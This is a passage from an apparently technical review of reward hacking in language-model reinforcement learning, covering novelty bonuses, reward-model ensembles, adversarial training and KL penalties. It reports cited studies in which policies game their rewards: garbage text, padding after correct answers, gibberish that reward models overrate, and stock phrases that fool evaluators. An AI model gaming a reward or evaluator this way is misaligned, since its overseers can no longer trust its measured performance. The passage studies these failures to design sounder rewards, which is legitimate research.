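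Language-model training has a sharper version of this problem. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Six correct answers might each earn a reward of 1 plus their novelty, with five having a novelty of 0.010 and one 0.011. After rescaling, the slightly more novel answer gets 2.24 and the others get −0.45. GRPO would give the same values to a group with one correct answer and five wrong ones, so a novelty difference of 0.001, which could come from a single changed phrase, counts as much as solving the problem.

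Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, avoid this by adding novelty after the rescaling:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation + γ × novelty

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the first term is zero when all the answers have the same R. With γ = 1, the six answers in the example get 0.010 or 0.011, so the difference between them stays tiny. Hu and colleagues chose this order mainly for groups that mix right and wrong answers, where differences in novelty would otherwise change how much correctness counts.

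### Novelty among correct answers

ExTra also limits the bonus to correct answers. The novelty of a correct answer is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to the other correct answers in its group and to the six most recent correct answers to the same prompt.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on six tests was 47.1% with GRPO and 51.1% with the gated bonus. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed solutions from promising intermediate steps, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Replacing embedding distance with a count of new four-word sequences lowered these figures to 51.0% and 68.2%, so the embeddings apparently captured more than new wording.

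The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that by default cuts off its input after 256 word pieces, while the policy could write up to 4,096 tokens. If Hu and colleagues kept the default, the bonus depended only on the beginning of a long solution. The short memory is another weakness. After one visit to a problem yields six correct answers, the memory contains nothing from earlier visits, so a policy could alternate between two styles and keep earning the bonus.

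Too much novelty hurt performance even with the gate. When Hu and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 5 in the full method, accuracy fell to 41.6% and the 16-attempt figure to 60.9%, both well below plain GRPO.

A made-up example suggests why. Suppose a familiar method solves a problem 90% of the time and has a novelty of 0.1, while an unusual method solves it 40% of the time and has a novelty of 0.6. If a correct answer earns 1 + γ × novelty and a wrong one earns nothing, the average rewards are

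familiar: 0.9 × (1 + 0.1γ)

unusual: 0.4 × (1 + 0.6γ)

At γ = 1, the familiar method earns 0.99 and the unusual one 0.64. At γ = 5, they earn 1.35 and 1.60, so training favours the method that usually fails. The gate ensures that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, but not that reliable methods earn more than unreliable ones. The unusual method's bonus would shrink as it became common, but the policy could then switch to another unreliable method.

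### Exploring with one model and training another

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (October 2026), Punjwani and Goldblum tested adding a novelty bonus directly to the task reward. They trained models using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, both with and without a gated bonus based on random network distillation. With the bonus, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 45.63% to 45.08% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 62.58% to 62.20% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.63% to 29.21% for Ministral-3-3B.

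The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct also fell slightly for all three models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, although more varied attempts are supposed to raise it. On tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following, the models trained with the bonus did modestly worse than before any of this training. The task reward covered only mathematics, so it could not correct losses in other areas.

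Punjwani and Goldblum's remedy is to give the bonus to a separate model:

1. Train an explorer on correctness plus a gated novelty bonus.
2. Keep only its solutions that are correct, end within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. Of these, keep the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same original model, on these solutions.
4. Train the student by reinforcement learning on correctness alone.

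The student never receives the novelty bonus, so it can learn from the explorer's discoveries without a direct incentive to be unusual. Punjwani and Goldblum tested three bonuses. In all three, the embedding is the average of the explorer's own internal activations over the tokens of a solution.

The nearest-neighbour bonus is the average cosine distance to the 16 closest solutions among the 4,096 most recent correct ones.

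The elliptical bonus is

√(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), where Σ = I + Σᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all past correct solutions, and I is the identity matrix. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it works as a counter for each direction in the space. If a new solution's embedding has length 1, n earlier solutions had the same embedding, and all the others were at right angles to it, the bonus is 1/√(1 + n). It starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 99 repetitions.

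Random network distillation gives the explorer a bonus equal to the difference between the outputs of a fixed random network and those of a second network trained to match it, averaged over three of the model's middle layers. The second network trains on the explorer's solutions, so the bonus shrinks for the kinds of solution it has seen often.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Training | Mean accuracy |
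|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.63% |
| DAPO with four times as many steps | 47.28% |
| Separate explorer, nearest-neighbour bonus | 47.37% |
| Separate explorer, elliptical bonus | 48.06% |
| Separate explorer, random network distillation | 48.93% |

All three versions with a separate explorer used the same total number of reinforcement-learning steps as the first row, split between explorer and student. The nearest-neighbour version only tied with the longer DAPO run, but used a quarter of the steps. Random network distillation reached 51.81% with several explorers and repeated rounds.

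The ranking of the three bonuses is less certain than the benefit of the whole procedure. Random network distillation used middle layers and the other two used the last layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The comparison also has no explorer without a bonus, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from filtering and fine-tuning.

### What a correctness gate blocks and what it leaves open

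Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when every solution could earn the bonus, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". Giving the bonus only to solutions with the correct final answer blocks nearly all of this, the crudest exploit, because garbage rarely ends in the right number.

The gate did not keep the explorer accurate. As the weight of the bonus increased from 0.25 to 2, the average number of different final answers the explorer gave to a competition problem rose from 11.6 to 23.6, compared with 8.5 for ordinary DAPO. Each problem has one right answer, so the additional answers were all wrong, and none of them had earned a bonus. As in the example above, the bonus probably reinforced unusual methods when they worked, and the explorer then used them on problems they didn't suit.

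The check also covers only the final answer. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the bonus usually made the explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning that the reasoning supported the final answer less well. DQO's policy earned a diversity reward by appending text after a correct answer, and such text would pass the same check. Keeping only the shortest correct solution to each problem should remove most of this padding before it reaches the student. In a test with three explorers, filtering for quality and length as well as correctness raised the student's accuracy from 48.95% to 49.47%.

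The separate explorer deals with damage to other abilities, which no gate on mathematics answers can detect. But all of these safeguards need a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and many uses of novelty rewards don't have one.

### Relative neighbour density and research ideas

Research ideas are an example. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, score the novelty of an idea by comparing it with about 28 million published papers in biomedicine, computer science and other fields. The obvious score is the average distance from the idea to its nearest papers:

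ND(v) = (1/Q) Σ d(v, vₖ), over the Q nearest papers

Here d is the cosine distance and Q is 50. Wang and colleagues call ND "neighbor density", although a higher value means emptier surroundings. Typical distances differ between fields, so an ordinary idea in a sparse field can have a higher ND than an original idea in a crowded one. Relative neighbour density corrects for this by comparing the idea with its own neighbours:

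score = 100 × (share of the 100 nearest papers whose ND is no higher than the idea's)

An idea scores 100 if its surroundings are at least as empty as those of every one of its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues tested the score without expert ratings by treating recent papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the journal *Nature Medicine* as novel, and older, highly cited papers from the same two places as not novel. A random novel paper scored higher than a random non-novel one 82.0% of the time for NeurIPS, 76.5% for *Nature Medicine* and 79.5% for both together, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on plain distance to the five nearest papers did slightly better on NeurIPS, at 85.6%, but fell to 36.2% on both together, worse than guessing.

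The correction for differences between fields clearly works. The evidence that the score measures originality is weaker, because a famous older paper has many follow-up papers around it almost by definition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups may be too easy to tell apart. Every paper in the test had passed peer review at a leading venue, so the test could not show how nonsense would score.

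In a hypothetical case, a sensible proposal to improve a known method for reading X-rays has an ND of 0.20. Its 100 neighbours have values between 0.15 and 0.30, and 40 of them are at or below 0.20, so it scores 40. A second proposal is to cure bone fractures by training hospital invoices to predict the tides. No paper is about anything similar, and the 50 nearest ones lie at an average distance of 0.45. Its 100 neighbours are ordinary papers on fractures, billing and oceanography. Each has plenty of similar work around it, so their values also range from 0.15 to 0.30. The incoherent proposal gets the maximum score of 100 because all these values are below 0.45.

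Long, vague nonsense may land near the centre of a group of papers, where its small distances to them would earn little reward. Specific but absurd combinations are the greater danger, and a language model can produce them easily. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that novelty without value yields arbitrary or incoherent ideas.

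Wang and colleagues propose relative neighbour density as a reward for reasoning models, but they did not train a policy on it. Such a policy would need a quality check, but often the only conclusive test of a research idea is to carry out the research. A designer would probably use another language model as the judge instead, and a policy can learn to exploit that too.

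## Gibberish that reward models prefer, and what ensembles can do

A designer who needs an automatic judge of quality usually trains a reward model on people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. A language model turns the prompt x and the answer y into an embedding φ(x, y), and a small scoring layer turns the embedding into a number. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe, that layer is a dot product with a list of learned weights η:

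r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Training adjusts η so that the predicted chance of people preferring y to y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

A lead of 2 points therefore means an 88% chance. In practice, developers train the language model and the scoring layer together, then freeze both while the policy trains.

A reward model learns from judgements of quality rather than estimating a density. Its score is the dot product of an embedding with η, which doesn't depend on how close the embedding is to any data. The score therefore keeps growing in the direction of η, even where annotators have judged no outputs, whereas a matching reward usually falls off far from the reference data. But a reward model depends on its encoder just as a density reward does, so an adversarial output can exploit either.

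### A search for high-scoring gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would give high scores to obviously meaningless text. Their main target, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They trained a second language model by reinforcement learning, with the target's score as its only feedback, and altered its outputs before scoring to move the search outside natural language. They tried two versions of this search and repeated both on a reward model built on Qwen3.

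The table gives average scores on 100 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt for each search.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The Llama-based reward model scored 97.6% of the outputs from the first search and all 800 from the second higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The outputs were mostly repeated fragments of code and of text in several languages. If the scores follow the standard formula for converting scores to preference odds, a lead of 16 points means odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

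Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not give high scores to all gibberish. The altered outputs also scored badly before training, averaging −18.15 in the second search, but optimization found exceptions that scored well. Score-only searches for image hubs were much less successful, but they could change the image only slightly.

An ordinary policy would have more trouble finding this gibberish because it starts from fluent text and usually trains with a KL penalty, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues switched off. The high scores can also depend on length. The first search's outputs scored above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's score, when cut to 1,792. A designer who screened only the beginning of each output would have noticed nothing unusual.

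They attacked each reward model separately and did not test whether gibberish found on one also scores well on the other. If it doesn't, using both models at once would be a good defence.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same output. The usual ways of combining scores R₁ to R_k are

mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ

minimum: the lowest of the Rᵢ

mean minus deviation: R̄ − λ × (standard deviation of the Rᵢ)

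where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts against an output. Suppose three encoders score three outputs, with λ = 1:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits one encoder | 0.95, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Good answer | 0.70, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Scores high on all three | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A policy trained on the first encoder alone would favor the exploit over the good answer. All three rules rank the good answer above the exploit. None of them demotes the last output, which may be excellent or may exploit an error that all three encoders share.

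### Early experiments with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. They trained five small reward models on its judgements, using the same pretrained model and data but different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the judgements to imitate disagreement among annotators.

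When ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, they improved the final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when some training judgements were flipped. Using the ensemble's minimum score, or its mean score minus the variance, led to no overoptimization in this setting, while using the mean alone led to overoptimization when judgements were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

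Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and drew a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained base with ensembles whose members did not. On a summarization task, they used each reward model or ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to judge how often that summary beat an ordinary one. At the largest of the three sizes, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-base ensemble, and 90.0% with a separate-base ensemble.

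Ensemble members with a shared base also share errors. One of these reward models gave the summaries it rated highest an average score of 2.88. Models with the same base scored those summaries at 2.63, and models with other bases at 2.35. Comparison with same-base models therefore revealed only about half of the exaggeration that comparison with other bases did. This is another reason to choose a held-out encoder from a different family.

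Reward models with separate bases still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model on an ensemble of them, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because including less information leads to fewer mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

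The studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they contained different kinds of error. Flipped judgements and random seeds produce errors that differ between ensemble members, and averaging removes these well. But a slight human preference for longer summaries is in every member's training data, so every member learns it and may extend it too far.

### How many independent scores an ensemble contains

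Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. Suppose J members have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the average error is

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

so the J members are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four members with unrelated errors halve the typical error. With ρ = 0.56 they are worth 1.5 members and cut it by only 18%. Adding more members can't bring the variance below ρσ².

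Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from several families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions that 100 people had answered. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine disagreed with the majority of people on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

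Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. Each score is the output's true quality plus that member's error, so raising the quality and lowering every error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Three scores of 0.90 could come from a quality of 0.90 with no error, or from a quality of 0.10 with a shared error of 0.80. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

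*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward is close enough to the true one on the starting model's outputs, the gains from training carry over to the true reward, and uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. But averaging brings the reward closer to the true one only to the extent that the models' errors cancel.

Measured gains from ensembles are modest. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school math problems and let reward models pick one. The average single reward model picked a correct solution about 7% of the time and a five-member ensemble 10%, while always picking a correct solution when there was one would have reached 37%. No other way of combining the scores did clearly better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between rules for combining scores,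 so the choice of members probably matters more than the rule.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble under longer optimization, rewarding a policy when language models from four families agreed that its answer to a math problem was correct. Accuracy first rose, then fell while the reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. With a single evaluator, it had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing that single evaluator the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the decline, which adding three more models had not done.

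### Training reward models on their own failures

A reward model can also learn from the outputs that exploit it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect about 1,000 answers on which the two reward models disagree strongly.
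2. Pair each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary one as better.
3. Add the pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new model in the same way, and repeat.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges found the attack answer worse than the ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

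After two rounds, these attacks no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones, and training was more stable than with an ensemble's mean or its mean minus deviation. However, in the experiments with a simulated judge, the best quality was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

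Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts quality. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for attack answers. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find exploits, but subtracting it from every score adds noise to the ranking of normal answers.

The method relies on the two reward models disagreeing, so it misses answers that both overrate. It also searches among fairly readable answers, and nobody has tested whether it protects against the kind of gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found. They suggest adding such gibberish to the training data.

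A density reward is fit only to reference points, not to rejected answers. The closest equivalent to adding rejected answers would be to collect bad outputs that score highly and divide the reference density by the density of those outputs. This would lower the reward near known exploits, but not near new ones.

### Whether an exploit of one encoder works on another

An ensemble of encoders protects a density reward only if an output that exploits one encoder fails on the others. Most of the evidence suggests that strings built to attack one text encoder do fail on others. The passages that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues planted almost never worked on a second encoder. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* also found limited transfer, mainly within model families, and less for passages meant to match a wide range of queries. Training a policy on many prompts would favor outputs of that broader kind.

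*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), however, reports that text optimized for one commercial embedding model had an average recall of 74% on other models, and above 60% on seven of the eight. The text may have transferred because it was full of words related to the query, which should score well with any encoder trained to match topics, rather than strange strings that exploit quirks of one network.

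Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes made directly to its internal representation. When they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in random seed, altered images fooled classifiers that weren't used to create them almost as often as those that were, but altered representations mostly failed to transfer. Similar training gives networks similar responses to inputs, even if their internal coordinates differ.

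A policy can change only the input, which is where transfer between encoders is possible. Adding an encoder with different coordinates does not by itself prevent transfer. If the second encoder is a rotation of the first, every coordinate may differ, but all distances are the same, and so is every density reward computed from them.

### Choosing encoders for a density reward

Nobody has measured which differences between encoders make the errors of a density reward independent, but the evidence on exploits suggests where to look.

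Sticky tokens depend on the tokenizer, and related encoders share them, so at least one encoder in the ensemble should have a different vocabulary. The effect of padding depends on the architecture, and is more direct in encoders that average their token vectors. Encoders also differ in how much text they read, and an ensemble can't penalize nonsense that comes after every member's cutoff.

Pretraining data should matter at least as much. Eisenstein and colleagues got some independence by changing only the seed and the sample of a single text collection. But Kohli's judges came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes, so using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

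The training objective may matter most, because it determines which differences an encoder ignores. Three encoders trained to match questions with relevant passages may all ignore whether an answer is true. An encoder trained on grammar or writing style would probably ignore different things. The image results are consistent with this: adding encoders with other objectives to Inception improved scores on encoders outside the loss. Nobody has directly compared adding frozen encoders with using one that keeps changing.

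Combining density rewards also requires a common scale. The same relative change in distance shifts the nearest-neighbour log density more in an embedding with more dimensions, so a 2,048-dimensional embedding would outweigh a 768-dimensional one in a plain average. Dividing each encoder's score by its typical variation on real outputs reduces this problem.

Averaging doesn't remove the mean-direction problem, even when the similarities are on a common scale. The average of three cosine similarities equals the cosine similarity of one long embedding made by joining the three normalized ones. That long embedding also has a mean direction, though a text can exploit it only by lying near the mean in all three encoders. Bland text might meet this condition, though an odd string is unlikely to. For diversity rewards and novelty bonuses, the minimum score across encoders is a natural choice, since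 an answer then has to be different under every encoder to score well.

Extra frozen encoders add little compute when the policy receives only scores. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per policy parameter, and encoding it takes about 2 per encoder parameter. An encoder with 300 million parameters would add about 1% to the compute needed to train a policy with 7 billion. The added compute is larger for image generators trained with gradients, because they also need a backward pass through each encoder.

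Ensembles of larger reward models take more compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several ways to reduce it. Developers can put several scoring layers on one shared network, give each member a small set of extra weights, or average the members' weights into a single model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one network did about as well as three complete reward models. Sharing a network is a useful way to save compute when the errors are in the scoring layers. But a density reward has no learned scoring layer, and several density estimates on one encoder would share all its blind directions.

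Encoders with unrelated errors are the scarcer resource, and an encoder used in the reward can no longer serve as an independent check. A designer who has found only three sufficiently different encoders may do better to use two in the reward and hold out the third to check the results.

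## KL constraints and penalties for leaving familiar regions

An ensemble is meant to make the reward more accurate. A KL penalty leaves the reward unchanged and makes it costly for the policy to move away from a reference model π₀, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. With R(y) as the reward for an output y, the objective becomes

maximize E_π[ R(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

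The coefficient β is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

−β E_π[ log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator does not add up to 1 over all outputs, but dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

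π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

For any two outputs y₁ and y₂, this gives

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

An output that is improbable under the reference model starts out behind, and each unit of extra reward is worth 1/β nats.

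Suppose the ordinary answers to a prompt have a total probability near 1 under the reference model and all earn the same reward. Two degenerate outputs earn 0.8 more. One is a random-looking string with a surprisal of 200 nats, meaning that its reference probability is e^(−200). Seventeen tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 have at least that much surprisal on average. The other is a repetitive loop that is much longer but has a surprisal of only 60 nats, because repeated tokens become predictable. If the first few copies total 50 nats and each later token adds 0.02, the loop can run for another 500 tokens before it reaches 60.

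| β | Value of the extra reward | Loop against ordinary answers | String against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 nats | 44 nats behind | 184 nats behind |
| 0.01 | 80 nats | 20 nats ahead | 120 nats behind |

At β = 0.05, the best policy almost never produces either output. At β = 0.01, the loop is e^20 (about 500 million) times as probable as all ordinary answers combined, while the string's probability remains negligible. The KL penalty has the same weakness as a fluency filter because both depend on how predictable the text is.

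The same arithmetic applies to whole groups of outputs, so the penalty restrains a group less the more often the reference model already produces it. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are bland and earn 0.3 more reward than the rest. Their rarity puts them only 4.6 nats behind, and at β = 0.05 the extra reward adds 0.3/0.05 = 6 nats. The optimal policy under the penalty then gives bland answers 80% of the time.

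### Log densities and clipping

An advantage of 0.8 is plausible for a cosine similarity, but a log density has a far wider range. In 768 dimensions, moving 1% closer to the nearest reference points raises the nearest-neighbour log density by 7.7, which at β = 0.05 offsets 154 nats of KL divergence. Moving 2% closer offsets 310 nats, which is more than the random-looking string requires.

A larger β can offset any fixed advantage, but the −d log r term in the nearest-neighbour log density has no maximum. If the estimate uses only the nearest neighbour, an exact copy of a reference text has r = 0 and receives an infinite reward, which no finite β can offset.

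A similar calculation applies to images, which can approach a reference point gradually. Suppose the probability that an ordinary output falls within r of the reference point shrinks like r^m, where m is the number of dimensions in which outputs vary there. The factor exp(R/β) grows like r^(−d/β), so Z is infinite unless β is greater than d/m. With d = 768 and m = 20, β must exceed 38. Below that, a policy can always improve its objective by concentrating its outputs closer to the reference point.

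Clipping removes the problem by forcing every reward into an interval of width w. Z is then at least exp(R_min/β), where R_min is the bottom of the interval, so

π*(y) ≤ π₀(y) exp(w/β)

With w = 1 and β = 0.05, no output can become more than e^20 times as probable as before. The loop starts with probability e^(−60), so its probability stays below e^(−40).

The ceiling's position also matters because the centre of a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions has a log density 384 nats higher than a typical sample. If the designer sets the ceiling at the median log density of held-out reference texts, the centre receives no more reward than the half of those texts with the highest density. Clipping does not correct errors between the floor and the ceiling. All outputs below the floor receive the same reward, so a policy that starts there gets no guidance from it.

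Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) warn that clipping can distort a reward whose extremes matter. A share-trading agent with clipped profits would get no extra reward for gains above the upper limit and no extra penalty for losses below the lower one. They also note that researchers training agents on Atari games clip score changes to between −1 and 1. A reward for matching real examples should lose little from clipping, because being far more typical than those examples has no value.

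Diversity rewards, which favor dissimilar text, can have the same problem. Kong and colleagues rewarded the logarithm of a reply's dissimilarity from earlier text, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1 did not keep the conversations coherent. Under their formula, cutting a reply's similarity to recent text from 0.99 to 0.2 would be worth about 31 nats.

The guarantee from clipping also assumes that the training algorithm uses the rewards unchanged. GRPO rescales them, so if seven of eight answers tie and one scores higher, the gap becomes 3.0 no matter how small it was. At β = 0.05, that gap offsets the KL penalty for 60 nats, which is about what the loop incurs.

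### How far a policy can move before quality falls

The formula for π* gives the best policy for the measured reward, but how the intended quality changes during optimization has to be measured. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, when they described overoptimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and optimized against reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion.

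They plotted the judge's score G against q = √KL, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and found two curves. When they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the score followed

G = q (a − b q)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

G = q (a − b log q)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at q = a/2b. The second peaks at q = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant across reward models while b shrank with reward model size, so larger reward models mainly postponed the decline.

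Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not change the judge's score at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did raise the measured reward at that distance, which widened the gap between the measured reward and the judge's score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and Coste and colleagues later found that a small KL penalty helped when combined with a cautious ensemble of reward models.

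KL distance is also a poor guide across training methods, so a budget that is safe for one may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. A policy can move far from its starting point without affecting the reward, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, targeted shift.

The overoptimization curve also appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

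Aouad and colleagues asked in September 2026 how large the KL budget should be. In their model the achievable gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further divergence adds risk without adding any achievable gain. The budget should therefore grow very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, justifies only about 6 more nats. They tested the effect of M by picking the best of up to 8,192 answers and by reweighting sampled answers with exp(R/β), but not by training a policy.

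### Rewards with heavy tails

Under the first half of that limit, σ√(2K), a policy 8 nats from its reference model can raise its average reward by at most four standard deviations. This follows from the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget sets no such limit when rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

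They treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference model, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To build one, choose a threshold t and raise the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward and costs roughly

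(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P₀(R > t) )

where P₀(R > t) is the probability of such scores under the reference model.

Suppose c = 10 and P₀(R > t) = 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy produces outputs with reward above t 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, P₀(R > t) = e^(−t), the average reward rises by about 10 and the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold.

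If true quality has a light tail, a policy that has barely moved from the reference model must have almost the same average quality. The measured reward can then be arbitrarily high with almost no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem requires no particular relation between errors and quality. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other policies.

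They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that one model gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Scores for random tokens looked normal with a second model and were ambiguous with the first. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 2.6 points above the average text, but producing it every time would take 1,340 nats of KL divergence. A KL penalty with β above 0.002 would suppress it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The same divergence would let a policy give only the best 1 in 600,000 of its ordinary answers.

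More recent searches have found much higher scores. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in 2026 scored up to 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average, which at β = 0.05 would offset 526 nats of KL divergence. Spread over 2,048 tokens, that is 0.26 nats per token. Random tokens add far more than that, but text made mostly of repeated fragments might add less.

A cosine similarity can't have a heavy tail because it can't exceed 1. If a reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference model can raise the mean reward by at most √(K/2), which is 0.07 for 0.01 nats. By contrast, the raw nearest-neighbour density grows like 1/r^d as the distance r to a reference point shrinks, so its tail is a power law and its mean can be infinite. Taking the logarithm makes the tail exponential, so the heavy-tail theorem no longer applies, but β must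 still exceed d/m.

Bounded rewards still allow ordinary overoptimization, as the loop shows. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes when errors have light tails and are independent of quality, but they suspect that errors are not independent in practice. Suppose, for example, that quality is normally distributed and large errors occur only for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, and searching harder stops producing better ones. Density rewards may well have errors of this kind, since bland text is middling and can lie close to everything in embedding space.

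### Chi-squared divergence between visited states

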